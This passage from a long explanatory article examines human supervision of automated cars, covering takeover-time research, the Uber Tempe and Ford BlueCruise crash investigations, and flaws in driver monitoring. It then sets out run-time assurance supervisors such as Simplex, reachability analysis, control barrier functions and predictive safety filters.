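| Audible request instead of only a visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |

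The estimates for closed eyes, traffic and audible requests each rest on five or fewer experiments. The effect of holding a device is better supported, and occurs because people have to put it down and move their hands to the wheel. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions by being more cautious.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time, and may check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. A driver who took four seconds may therefore have been able to take over sooner. A very short takeover time may be a bad sign, because it often comes from a driver braking or swerving in a hurry.

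An average takeover time can make an unsafe system look safe because crashes come from the slowest responses. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, notes that takeover times usually have a long tail on the slow side. In one experiment it lists, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If these times followed a log-normal distribution, a standard shape for data with a long right tail, about one driver in 12 would need more than the seven seconds' notice commonly used in research, and about one in 80 would need more than ten.

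The published averages probably also miss some of the worst cases. As Zhang and colleagues point out, someone who never responds has no takeover time, so researchers leave them out of the average. If 19 drivers respond in three seconds and the twentieth hits the obstacle without responding, the reported average is still three seconds. Most of the experiments also tested the same people repeatedly, and a second takeover is about a second faster than a first. An ordinary driver may go months without a serious takeover, and is more like a first-time participant when one happens.

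Nearly all of the experiments took place in simulators, where a crash can't injure the driver, so takeover times in real cars may be quite different. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with an average time of only 1.14 seconds. Those figures are also biased, because they leave out errors that nobody caught.

Liang and colleagues compare experiments on how much notice a car should give before the driver must take over. The recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the speed, the situation and what counted as a good takeover. More notice is not always better, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore favour notice that adapts to the driver and the situation, and propose measuring the "takeover buffer", which is the notice given minus the time the driver takes to take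 control. A negative buffer means that the car reaches the limit of its abilities before anyone has taken over.

Adapting the notice would help a driver who is holding a phone and needs an extra second or two, but the car has to predict early enough that it will reach its limits. That is easier for the end of a motorway than for a bag that appears from behind another car, and Level 2 systems often give no notice.

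### Why better automation can be more dangerous

If people watch less carefully as automation improves, an improvement could in principle make the combination of person and machine less safe. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, make this argument about test cars with safety drivers. They treat the driver and the automation as one system. An error causes trouble when the automation makes it and the supervisor fails to deal with it, so the rate of uncaught errors is:

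U = F × M

Here F is how often the automation makes a dangerous error, and M is the fraction of those errors that the supervisor misses or handles badly. Engineers work to reduce F, but Koopman and Osyk argue that M rises as F falls, because supervisors find it harder to stay ready for rare errors.

The following numbers are invented to show how this could play out:

| Automation errors (F) | Share missed (M) | Uncaught errors (U) |
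|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 1% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 20% | 1 per 50,000 miles |
| 1 per 1,000,000 miles | 50% | 1 per 2,000,000 miles |

Between the first row and the second, the automation becomes ten times better, but uncaught errors become twice as common. A tenfold improvement in the automation makes the combination less safe if the supervisor becomes more than ten times as likely to miss an error. This effect is limited because M cannot exceed 100%. Once the automation alone makes fewer than one error per 100,000 miles, the combination is safer than in the first row even if the supervisor misses every error. Before that point, the danger is that the automation works well enough for people to stop paying attention but still needs supervision.

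Safety drivers can report only the errors they catch, so a company could easily misread this stage as progress. Drivers would intervene about once every 1,000 miles in the first row and about once every 12,500 miles in the second. By that measure, the car would seem more than 12 times better, even though the number of uncaught errors had doubled.

Test mileage might not reveal the problem either. California generally requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver. Over that distance, the car in the second row would make about five dangerous errors. The safety driver would have about a one in three chance of catching all five, so a company could easily finish the test with a clean record and conclude that its supervision worked.

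To judge whether a miss rate of 20% is plausible, we can compare it with the test-track drivers, who missed 28% after only half an hour. But they faced a deliberately difficult event with three seconds to respond, and many errors on the road develop more slowly. In the 1993 flight simulator experiment, people caught fewer failures when the automation was consistently reliable, which supports the general direction of the argument. The experiment did not measure how steeply M rises for a car that errs once in 10,000 miles, and measuring that directly would take enormous mileage. Koopman and Osyk have identified a real risk, but whether a particular improvement makes a particular car more dangerous depends on numbers that companies would have to measure.

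The argument applies at least as strongly to privately owned Level 2 cars. If an owner drives 10,000 miles a year, the automation in the second row would make one dangerous error a year. The owner would have about 12 months of good experience between errors, and no employer would check whether they were still paying attention.

### Do training, breaks and a second person help?

Companies that employ supervisors can reply that these experiments mostly tested ordinary drivers. They can train their staff, limit shifts and put two people in the car. Koopman and Osyk, who do not claim that supervision is hopeless, want companies to show that the supervisor is alert and can handle the automation's errors, and that those errors follow a pattern a person can realistically supervise.

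Practising a takeover seems to help drivers more than hearing about the automation's limits. A classroom explanation did not prevent crashes on the Swedish test track, even though it mentioned objects in the lane. With practice, drivers' second takeover is about a second faster than their first. Bainbridge had already argued that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because operators get so little practice on the job. It would make sense for companies to stage failures on a closed track, including ones where the car does not brake and gives no warning, because seeing such a failure gives drivers a reason to doubt the car that a classroom explanation can't.

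Experienced professionals may also supervise better. For *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight Dutch driving assessors into real traffic jams in November 2024, for a little over an hour each on average. The assessors sat at a dummy wheel in the back while a hired driver imitated the automation. They kept scanning the traffic and took control 43 times without being asked, often because they disliked how a situation was developing.

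That is encouraging, but the researchers had told the assessors to monitor the system and describe their thoughts aloud, which makes it hard to drift off. The car also asked them to take over about once every seven minutes, so they were not watching automation that nearly always works. Like the supervisor in the first row of the table, they had frequent reminders that the automation needs help.

Breaks can counter the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. May Mobility gives its remote workers less rest, with a ten-minute break after 75 minutes, but answering requests is less monotonous than watching a pointer. Short shifts are unlikely to correct misplaced trust, however. The drivers on the test track had been supervising for only 30 minutes when they hit the object, and a break does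 not make drivers forget that the car has braked correctly many times.

A second person can catch lapses that the driver cannot notice. In the Autopilot study, one driver went 15 seconds without noticing a visual warning to hold the wheel, and was then confused by the alarm that followed. A safety driver in the passenger seat told the driver to look at the display and put both hands back on the wheel, which the driver did two seconds later. This is one case, and the danger was small, but it shows how a colleague can help someone who has lost track of what the car is doing.

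A second person adds less protection if both people tend to miss the same errors. If each missed 20% of errors independently, both would miss only 4%, and the car in the second row of the table would go from one uncaught error per 50,000 miles to one per 250,000. Lapses from boredom might be fairly independent, since one person can be alert while the other daydreams. Expectations are less independent, because two colleagues who have spent months in the same car will probably both expect it to brake. Each may also assume that the other is watching. Unless the second person has their own brake pedal, they also have to warn the first, and shouting a warning uses up part of the same three seconds.

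## What do crashes show about a human last line of defence?

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each of its self-driving test cars. One sat at the wheel, ready to take over, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet simple enough for the driver to use and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. About five months later, on the evening of March 18, 2018, one of the cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

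The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash in enough detail to show whether the person or the software failed, and at which of the four steps of supervision.

### Tempe: detected for 5.6 seconds

The car, a Volvo with Uber's automation added, was travelling at 44 mph (about 20 metres per second) when its radar first detected the pedestrian. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, but nothing blocked the view between her and the car.

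| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
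| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Wait ends; alarm sounds and software plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The software detected the pedestrian early but failed to predict her path correctly for more than four seconds. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's trainers did expect this, and had operators practise with motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

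Uber's engineers included the one-second wait because they worried that the car would brake or swerve violently for hazards that did not exist. When avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. The car did not signal to the operator that the wait had begun. After the wait, the car would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it slowed gently and sounded an alarm, which in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact.

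A rough calculation suggests that removing the wait alone would have changed little. The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the wait began, and Uber let braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If the car had started braking at once under that limit, it would still have hit her at around 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast and allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact. Under those rules, the car would have hit her at around 23 mph.

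The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's automation was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results on a closed course with a real car and a dummy.

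That left only the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. Noticing is the first of the four steps, and she did it too late to carry out the other three.

NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. There was little time to stop short of the pedestrian, because the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact and the operator would have had to brake fully within the next 1.9 seconds. On the Swedish test track, more than a quarter of drivers with a similar amount of time to respond hit an obstacle they were looking straight at. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times with the automation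 driving, so she too might have waited to see whether the car would slow down. But Volvo's simulations suggest that even late braking could have saved the pedestrian.

Uber could have checked whether operators were watching the road, because a camera filmed the driver's seat. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award a few months earlier. When testing resumed that December, Uber put a second person back in the car and added a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

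### San Antonio and Philadelphia: two hands-free Fords

In early 2024, two Fords running BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles eight days apart, killing three people. BlueCruise had a camera that continuously checked the driver, but neither the driver nor the car braked or steered in either crash. The NTSB investigated the crashes together and published its findings in March 2026.

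The driver in San Antonio was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The road was straight and lit, and the stopped Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed of 75 mph. Allowing for the distance needed to stop, he had more than nine seconds to start braking. In the last five seconds, his eyes moved as follows:

- screen, 1.4 seconds
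- road, 0.4 seconds
- screen, 1.6 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
- screen, 1.0 second
- road, 0.2 seconds

He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Like the operator in Tempe, he failed to notice the danger in time.

The Philadelphia driver had less time. At 3:16 a.m. she was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when her Ford struck a Hyundai whose driver had stopped to help a broken-down Toyota in front. The crash killed the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota. Investigators estimated that her blood alcohol was roughly twice the legal limit and thought she was probably using her phone.

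The curve in the road limited her view to about 160 metres. At her speed, she would have had to brake hard within about 2.8 seconds of the Hyundai coming into view, which is close to the average takeover time in experiments. At 45 mph, she would have had about 6.5 seconds. BlueCruise had let her set a speed that made supervising much harder on a stretch of road where it was already difficult.

Ford's engineers, like Uber's, had faced the problem of false alarms. Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control deliberately ignores vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because at long range a sign or a bridge can resemble a stopped car, and braking for one could endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention this. Emergency braking has no 65 mph cut-off, but it requires a confidence score of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the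 stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0.

Both companies therefore reduced false alarms by making their cars less ready to brake, and relied on a person to brake when the car missed a real hazard. This can be reasonable if the person is watching. But stopped vehicles on fast roads are rare, so a driver may use the system for months without learning that it can fail to brake for them.

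Other drivers had just avoided the same obstacles. In San Antonio, a woman in a Chevrolet without cruise control changed lanes to avoid the Honda, faster than usual but without jerking the wheel. In Philadelphia, the driver of a Hyundai Genesis swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and crashed into the barriers, though she was unhurt. These cases fit the test-track finding that drivers who are still steering respond better to obstacles, but two drivers are a very small sample. The Genesis may also have blocked the Ford driver's view of the stopped cars until late. Investigators could not tell, because the Ford recorded only two seconds of data about the vehicles ahead of it.

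The Genesis driver noticed the danger, judged it correctly and chose to swerve, but could not do so safely. A supervisor who takes over suddenly at motorway speed runs the same risk.

### How driver monitoring works

A driver monitoring system infers attention from something it can measure. The older method measures small forces on the steering wheel, which show that someone is probably touching the wheel but not where they are looking. Drivers can defeat this method by hanging a weight on the wheel, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, now tests for this trick.

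The newer method uses a camera. In the Fords, it sits on top of the steering column, facing the driver, and software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. The software divides the view into zones, such as the windscreen, the central screen and the side windows, and counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen. If the driver looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the car displays a warning and usually sounds a chime, though the chime comes three seconds after the warning if the driver is looking at the instrument display. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds continuous sound and vibration, and finally brakes to a crawl or a stop.

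In San Antonio, the driver spent four of the final five seconds before the crash looking at the screen. The monitoring system detected where he was looking but still rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. A look at the road of just 0.2 seconds reset its five-second timer. A driver could therefore look away for almost five seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 165 metres between glances.

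The system failed differently in Philadelphia. It recorded that the driver was looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but a picture it took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put another driver in the same position in an identical car and asked him to look at a phone held in the same place. The system consistently classified this as looking through the windscreen. Its camera points at the driver's face, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the glass.

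A camera that tracks gaze may also miss signs that a driver is unfit to supervise. Ford designed this one to detect distraction, and it could not detect drowsiness or drunkenness. US law required regulators to issue a rule by November 2024 on drunk-driving prevention technology in new cars, but they had not proposed one when the investigation ended.

### Can better monitoring repair human supervision?

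Some of these flaws are easy to fix. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, already requires more than Ford's system provided. To earn the top marks, a car must respond after the driver has looked away for three seconds instead of five. It must also detect when short glances away add up to ten seconds within any 30, and restart that count only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. Another requirement covers phones held near the top of the steering wheel.

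It is uncertain whether these rules would have prevented the San Antonio crash. According to NTSB, the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That seems slightly too high, because it includes a long look away that set off an alert 29 seconds before the crash, and almost all of that look must have come before the 30 seconds began. Without it, the known looks away total 9 to 12 seconds, which may or may not have reached Euro NCAP's ten-second limit. The detailed record also covers only the last five seconds, and the count would have restarted if he had looked at the road for two full seconds just before that.

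The three-second rule would have helped more predictably. The driver received a second alert eight seconds before impact, and the stricter rule would have issued it at least two seconds earlier, or about 67 metres of travel.

When that alert sounded, the Honda was in view about 270 metres ahead, and he still had more than five seconds to begin braking. The alert did not escalate, so he evidently looked up, but he either did not see the Honda or did not realise that it was stationary. Within about three seconds, he was looking at the screen again.

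Driver monitoring therefore works best against the first failure in supervision, in which the driver looks away for too long and misses the hazard. It helps much less when the driver sees the obstacle but expects the car to deal with it, as nearly all of those who crashed on the Swedish test track did. A camera cannot show whether a driver looking at a stopped car is about to brake or is waiting for the automation to brake.

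Stricter monitoring could also irritate drivers, who look away for good reasons such as checking mirrors. Monitoring the driver therefore involves the same trade-off between false alarms and misses as monitoring the road. A system that ignores every brief glance away will miss a pattern like the one in San Antonio, but if every glance triggers a warning, drivers will learn to disregard the warnings or cover the camera.

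NTSB still considers driver monitoring good enough to require, and has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require it in all new cars with Level 2 automation. The system would have to add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and alert drivers early enough to limit how long they look away. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard.

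The investigators' other recommendations rely less on the driver. They want Ford to prevent excessive speeding and to stop people from using BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, which its cars allowed. In Philadelphia, a lower speed would have given a sober and attentive driver more than twice as long to react. It would also have made the emergency braking more likely to help, even with an impaired and inattentive driver.

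### Crashes that never happened

Investigators learn about human supervision mostly from the crashes it failed to prevent, and the record of those crashes is incomplete. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes in which Level 2 automation was on within the previous 30 seconds. But Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents and Tesla reported 2,439. NTSB suspects that much of this gap comes from differences in reporting, because Tesla's cars usually notify the company of a crash automatically and Ford's do not. The totals are weak evidence of which cars are safer, especially without the number of miles driven.

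Uber's crash record before Tempe did not show how often operators had stopped the software from causing a crash. In the preceding 18 months, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, most often from behind. Two more were vandalism by passers-by. In the remaining two, one test car struck a bent post in a cycle lane, and another hit a parked car when its operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Someone reading this list in early 2018 could easily have concluded that the main danger was other people's driving.

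Tesla's robotaxis in Austin raise the same problem, because they have had crashes with monitors aboard. Those crashes are what remained after the monitors had done their work. In the formula introduced earlier, U = F × M, they correspond to U, the errors that nobody caught. To learn how well the software drives by itself, we need F, the errors it made, and that requires knowing M, the share the monitors missed:

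F = U / M

Suppose the software contributed to ten crashes in a given period. Without the monitors, there would still have been ten crashes if they had missed every dangerous error, but 20 if they had missed half and 100 if they had missed only one in ten. The same crash count could therefore come from software that hardly needs a monitor or from software that would crash ten times as often without one.

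The calculation should leave out crashes in which another car hits the robotaxi from behind, because a monitor can do little about them. It also needs to account for crashes that monitors cause, such as when Uber's operator swerved into a parked car.

Comparing crash rates before and after a company removes its monitors would eventually show the monitors' effect, if the cars drove on similar roads and the software stayed the same. But the public would be exposed to any added risk in the meantime. A company can get an earlier estimate by recording every intervention and simulating what would have happened without it. Volvo and Uber both used simulation after the Tempe crash to test whether different software would have prevented it, and companies can use the same method to estimate whether an intervention prevented a crash. The results depend on assumptions about how other people would have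 reacted, such as whether a cyclist would have stopped in time. Outsiders would need to see the interventions and the assumptions, as well as the final count of prevented crashes, to check the results.

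## How does a model-based supervisor decide when to step in?

On the Swedish test track, drivers saw the obstacle and waited to find out whether the car would brake. A model-based supervisor replaces that wait with a calculation, which it repeats many times a second. For a car approaching a stopped vehicle, it needs six parts:

- **State estimate:** the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, based on sensor readings.
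- **Model of motion:** equations that predict how speed and distance will change if the car brakes, accelerates or steers.
- **Safe set:** the combinations of speed and distance from which the car can still avoid a collision if it acts correctly from now on.
- **Test of the proposed action:** a check on whether the nominal controller's next command would take the car out of the safe set.
- **Backup controller:** a simple, trusted behaviour, such as full braking.
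- **Switching rule:** the conditions under which the backup controller takes over and later gives control back.

Engineers call this run-time assurance, because the supervisor checks commands while the machine is running. Nobody has to prove beforehand that the nominal controller will never make a mistake. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the supervisor needs only the nominal controller's command, not how the controller arrived at it. The same supervisor can therefore watch a person, a neural network or conventional software, and a company can update its driving software without verifying the supervisor again.

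### A simple controller that guards a complex one

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its three components. An advanced controller, which may include unverified software such as machine learning, normally runs the machine. A simpler baseline controller can take over from it. A decision module chooses between the two. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance, but not the advanced controller. In a car, the advanced controller could be a neural network that drives through city traffic, while the baseline controller might only brake and stay in lane, which is much easier to verify.

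*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a decision module that predicts what would happen if the advanced controller ran for one more control interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and the baseline controller ran from then on. If the machine would stay safe, the module lets the advanced controller's command through. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over immediately.

The supervisor allows a command only if full braking would still keep the car safe afterwards. If the command fails that test, the supervisor brakes fully now, which the previous check already found to be safe. As long as full braking would keep the car safe at the start, the car can therefore always brake safely, whatever the advanced controller does, even though the supervisor checks only one command at a time.

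Requiring that the backup controller be certified in advance rules out some powerful methods that are hard to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks at run time can replace this certification. The backup controller proposes escape plans, and the supervisor checks each one. If a plan fails the check, the machine can follow the last plan that passed. In one of their case studies, simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

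The supervisor must still run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that an operating system fault can crash the decision module or the safety controller and leave the machine unprotected. A supervisor that shares a computer with the driving software may therefore fail along with the software it should correct.

### Will the car still be able to escape?

A cruder supervisor that checked only whether the car was about to hit something would often step in too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph, which has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no safety rule at present, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental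 problem of safety-critical control is that an action can seem harmless now but make a later catastrophe unavoidable.

For a car heading straight towards a stopped vehicle, the edge of the safe set is the stopping distance:

D = vδ + v²/(2b)

Here v is the car's speed, δ is the delay before the brakes take effect, and b is the rate at which the car slows down. Take a speed of 20 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared (m/s²), slightly gentler than the hard braking in earlier examples. The stopping distance is:

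20 × 0.2 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 4 + 33.3 = 37.3 metres

If a person takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the braking distance stays the same, but the car travels 30 metres during the delay, for a total of 63.3 metres. Between 63.3 and 37.3 metres from the obstacle, a driver who has not yet reacted can no longer stop in time, but the supervisor can. The car covers those 26 metres in 1.3 seconds. A supervisor can therefore wait until an attentive driver would already have braked and still prevent the collision. It could also have stopped for the dummy car on the Swedish track, which came into view about 60 metres ahead at a similar speed, if its sensors had recognised the object at once.

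The test has to use the car's predicted state after the proposed command. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the obstacle and the supervisor checks every half-second, an unusually long interval that makes the effect easier to see. If the car holds its speed, it will be 40 metres away at the next check and will need 37.3 metres to stop. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it will be 39.8 metres away but moving at 21 metres per second, and will need 41 metres to stop. The supervisor should therefore let the car hold its speed but not accelerate.

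A single formula describes the whole safe set in this example, but engineers rarely have one for a car steering through traffic. The supervisor can instead simulate its backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues compare this with calculating the safe set in advance, which leaves less to compute on the road but becomes impractical for complex machines and often excludes states that are safe. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, although small errors grow as it predicts further ahead.

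### Taking over and handing back

A supervisor that steps in as early as possible will irritate the people it protects. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the US Air Force dealt with this problem in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which it fitted to F-16 fighters from 2014. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up hard. If that path comes too close to the terrain, the system performs the manoeuvre.

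To find out how long an automatic recovery should wait to avoid being a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had fighter pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. They concluded that it should start with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. In the car example, that threshold is about 67 metres from the obstacle, 30 metres before the last point at which the car can brake in time. Drivers may have a different threshold, but carmakers could measure it in a similar way.

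The system's requirements ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so, and they would then have no protection.

The supervisor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it releases the brakes as soon as its test is satisfied, a faulty nominal controller may speed up again, and the car will alternate between braking and driving. A latched supervisor keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as the car stopping or a person approving the return. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The decision module in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) switches back once the machine is safe and stable.

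Supervisors that rely on backup manoeuvres can also differ in how often they interfere. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the set of states in which each leaves the nominal controller's commands unchanged. The methods below differ in how they find that set and choose a correction.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the safe set by treating control as a game against the worst possible disturbance. It gives every state x a value V, which it works out backwards from the end of a chosen period:

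V(x, k) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′, k + 1)}

Here k counts time steps, and ℓ is the current safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle. The controller chooses the command u to make the outcome as good as possible, while the disturbance w makes it as bad as possible. Together, u and w lead to the next state, x′. At the final step, V equals ℓ.

V is the smallest margin the car will have over the whole period if it responds as well as it can to the worst disturbance. If V is positive, the car can stay safe. If we ignore the brake delay, V for a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from the obstacle, is 50 − 33.3 = 16.7 metres, the gap that would remain after full braking. If the disturbance could reduce the braking by 1 m/s², the car would need 40 metres to stop and V would fall to 10 metres.

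The method is attractive mainly because an exact calculation gives the largest possible safe set for the chosen model, so a supervisor that uses it never has to intervene earlier than the model requires. The guarantee assumes that the model is correct, disturbances stay within their stated limits, and the period is long enough to include the danger.

The amount of computation rises very quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values each for speed and distance has 10,000 points. A model with eight variables would need 10¹⁶ points at the same resolution, far too many to calculate directly.

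*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to approximate V for a car described by eight variables, including its speed, steering angle and sideways slip. The calculation covers the next 12 seconds in steps of 0.05 seconds. The network's inputs also include the shape of the track and the grip of the tyres, so the same network can work on different tracks and surfaces if it receives roughly the right grip value. While the car is moving, the supervisor tests 129 possible commands and, from those that pass, chooses the one closest to the driver's request. If none passes, a separate recovery controller takes over.

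This supervisor kept a full-size car within its boundaries even when a professional driver tried to leave them. But Sahin and colleagues describe their safe set as uncertified because the network only approximates V and could rate an unsafe state as safe. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tries to make such approximations more accurate by adding trajectories along the edge of the safe set to the training data. This focus is sensible because an error at the edge could change the supervisor's decision.

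### Control barrier functions

A supervisor that switches to full braking at the last moment may be safe but unpleasant to ride with. Control barrier functions allow a more gradual response. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the stopped vehicle, again ignoring the brake delay, h can be the gap that would remain after full braking:

h = d − v²/(2b)

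Here d is the distance to the obstacle. The supervisor then limits how quickly h can shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how quickly the car may approach the edge. The smaller h gets, the more slowly it is allowed to shrink, and at zero it cannot shrink at all. So if h starts out positive, it never becomes negative.

This condition becomes a limit on the car's acceleration, u. The distance shrinks at a rate of v while the speed changes at a rate of u, so:

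dh/dt = −v − vu/b

Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives:

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

If α is 0.5 per second and the car is 50 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second, then h is 16.7 metres. The limit is 6 × (0.5 × 16.7/20 − 1) = −3.5 m/s², so the car must brake at 3.5 m/s² or harder. At 80 metres and the same speed, h is 46.7 metres and the car may accelerate at up to 1 m/s².

The next table shows the limit at different distances for a car still travelling at 20 metres per second. A negative number means the car must brake.

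| Distance to obstacle | Limit if α = 0.5 | Limit if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | +1.0 m/s² | No practical limit |
| 60 m | −2.0 m/s² | No practical limit |
| 50 m | −3.5 m/s² | +4.0 m/s² |
| 40 m | −5.0 m/s² | −2.0 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | −6.0 m/s² | −6.0 m/s² |

Both settings prevent the collision in this model, but they would feel very different to a driver. With α at 0.5, the supervisor starts slowing the car at 73 metres, before many attentive drivers would brake. With α at 2, it starts at 43 metres and has to brake harder. The choice of α therefore affects comfort and false alarms as well as safety.

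Having found the limit, the supervisor picks the allowed acceleration closest to the one the nominal controller requested:

minimise (u − u_requested)², subject to u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 50 metres with α at 0.5, if the driver requests an acceleration of 1 m/s², the supervisor brakes at 3.5 m/s² instead. A driver who is already braking at 5 m/s² notices no change, because that request is within the limit. When the supervisor can also steer, it compares combinations of steering and braking and chooses the one that differs least from the request. The designer must decide how to weigh a change in steering against a change in speed.

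This calculation is a small optimisation problem that a car's computer can solve in every control cycle. The main difficulty is finding a suitable h beforehand. Hobbs and colleagues give two conditions for the guarantee: obeying the limit must keep the machine in the safe set, and the machine must always be able to obey it. The formula above meets the second condition because it never requires more than 6 m/s² of braking while h is positive. If the designer had assumed the car could brake at 8 m/s², the supervisor could eventually command more braking than the car can deliver.

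The car travels 4 metres in the 0.2 seconds before the brakes respond, so the supervisor should also calculate the limit for the position the car will have reached by then. At 50 metres, this raises the required braking from 3.5 to 4.1 m/s².

Engineers can combine barrier functions with reachability. Sahin and colleagues use their learned value V in place of h and limit how quickly it can fall, so they don't have to find a formula for h by hand.

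### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans an escape every time it checks a command. It uses model predictive control, a method that repeatedly optimises a sequence of future commands, applies the first one and then plans again. In its usual form, the filter solves this problem:

minimise |u₀ − u_requested|² over the commands u₀, u₁, …, u_N−1

The filter searches for a plan in which every state the model predicts obeys the safety rules, every command is within the machine's physical limits, and the final state is one that engineers already know to be safe, such as a standstill clear of traffic. If the requested command can begin such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the closest command that can.

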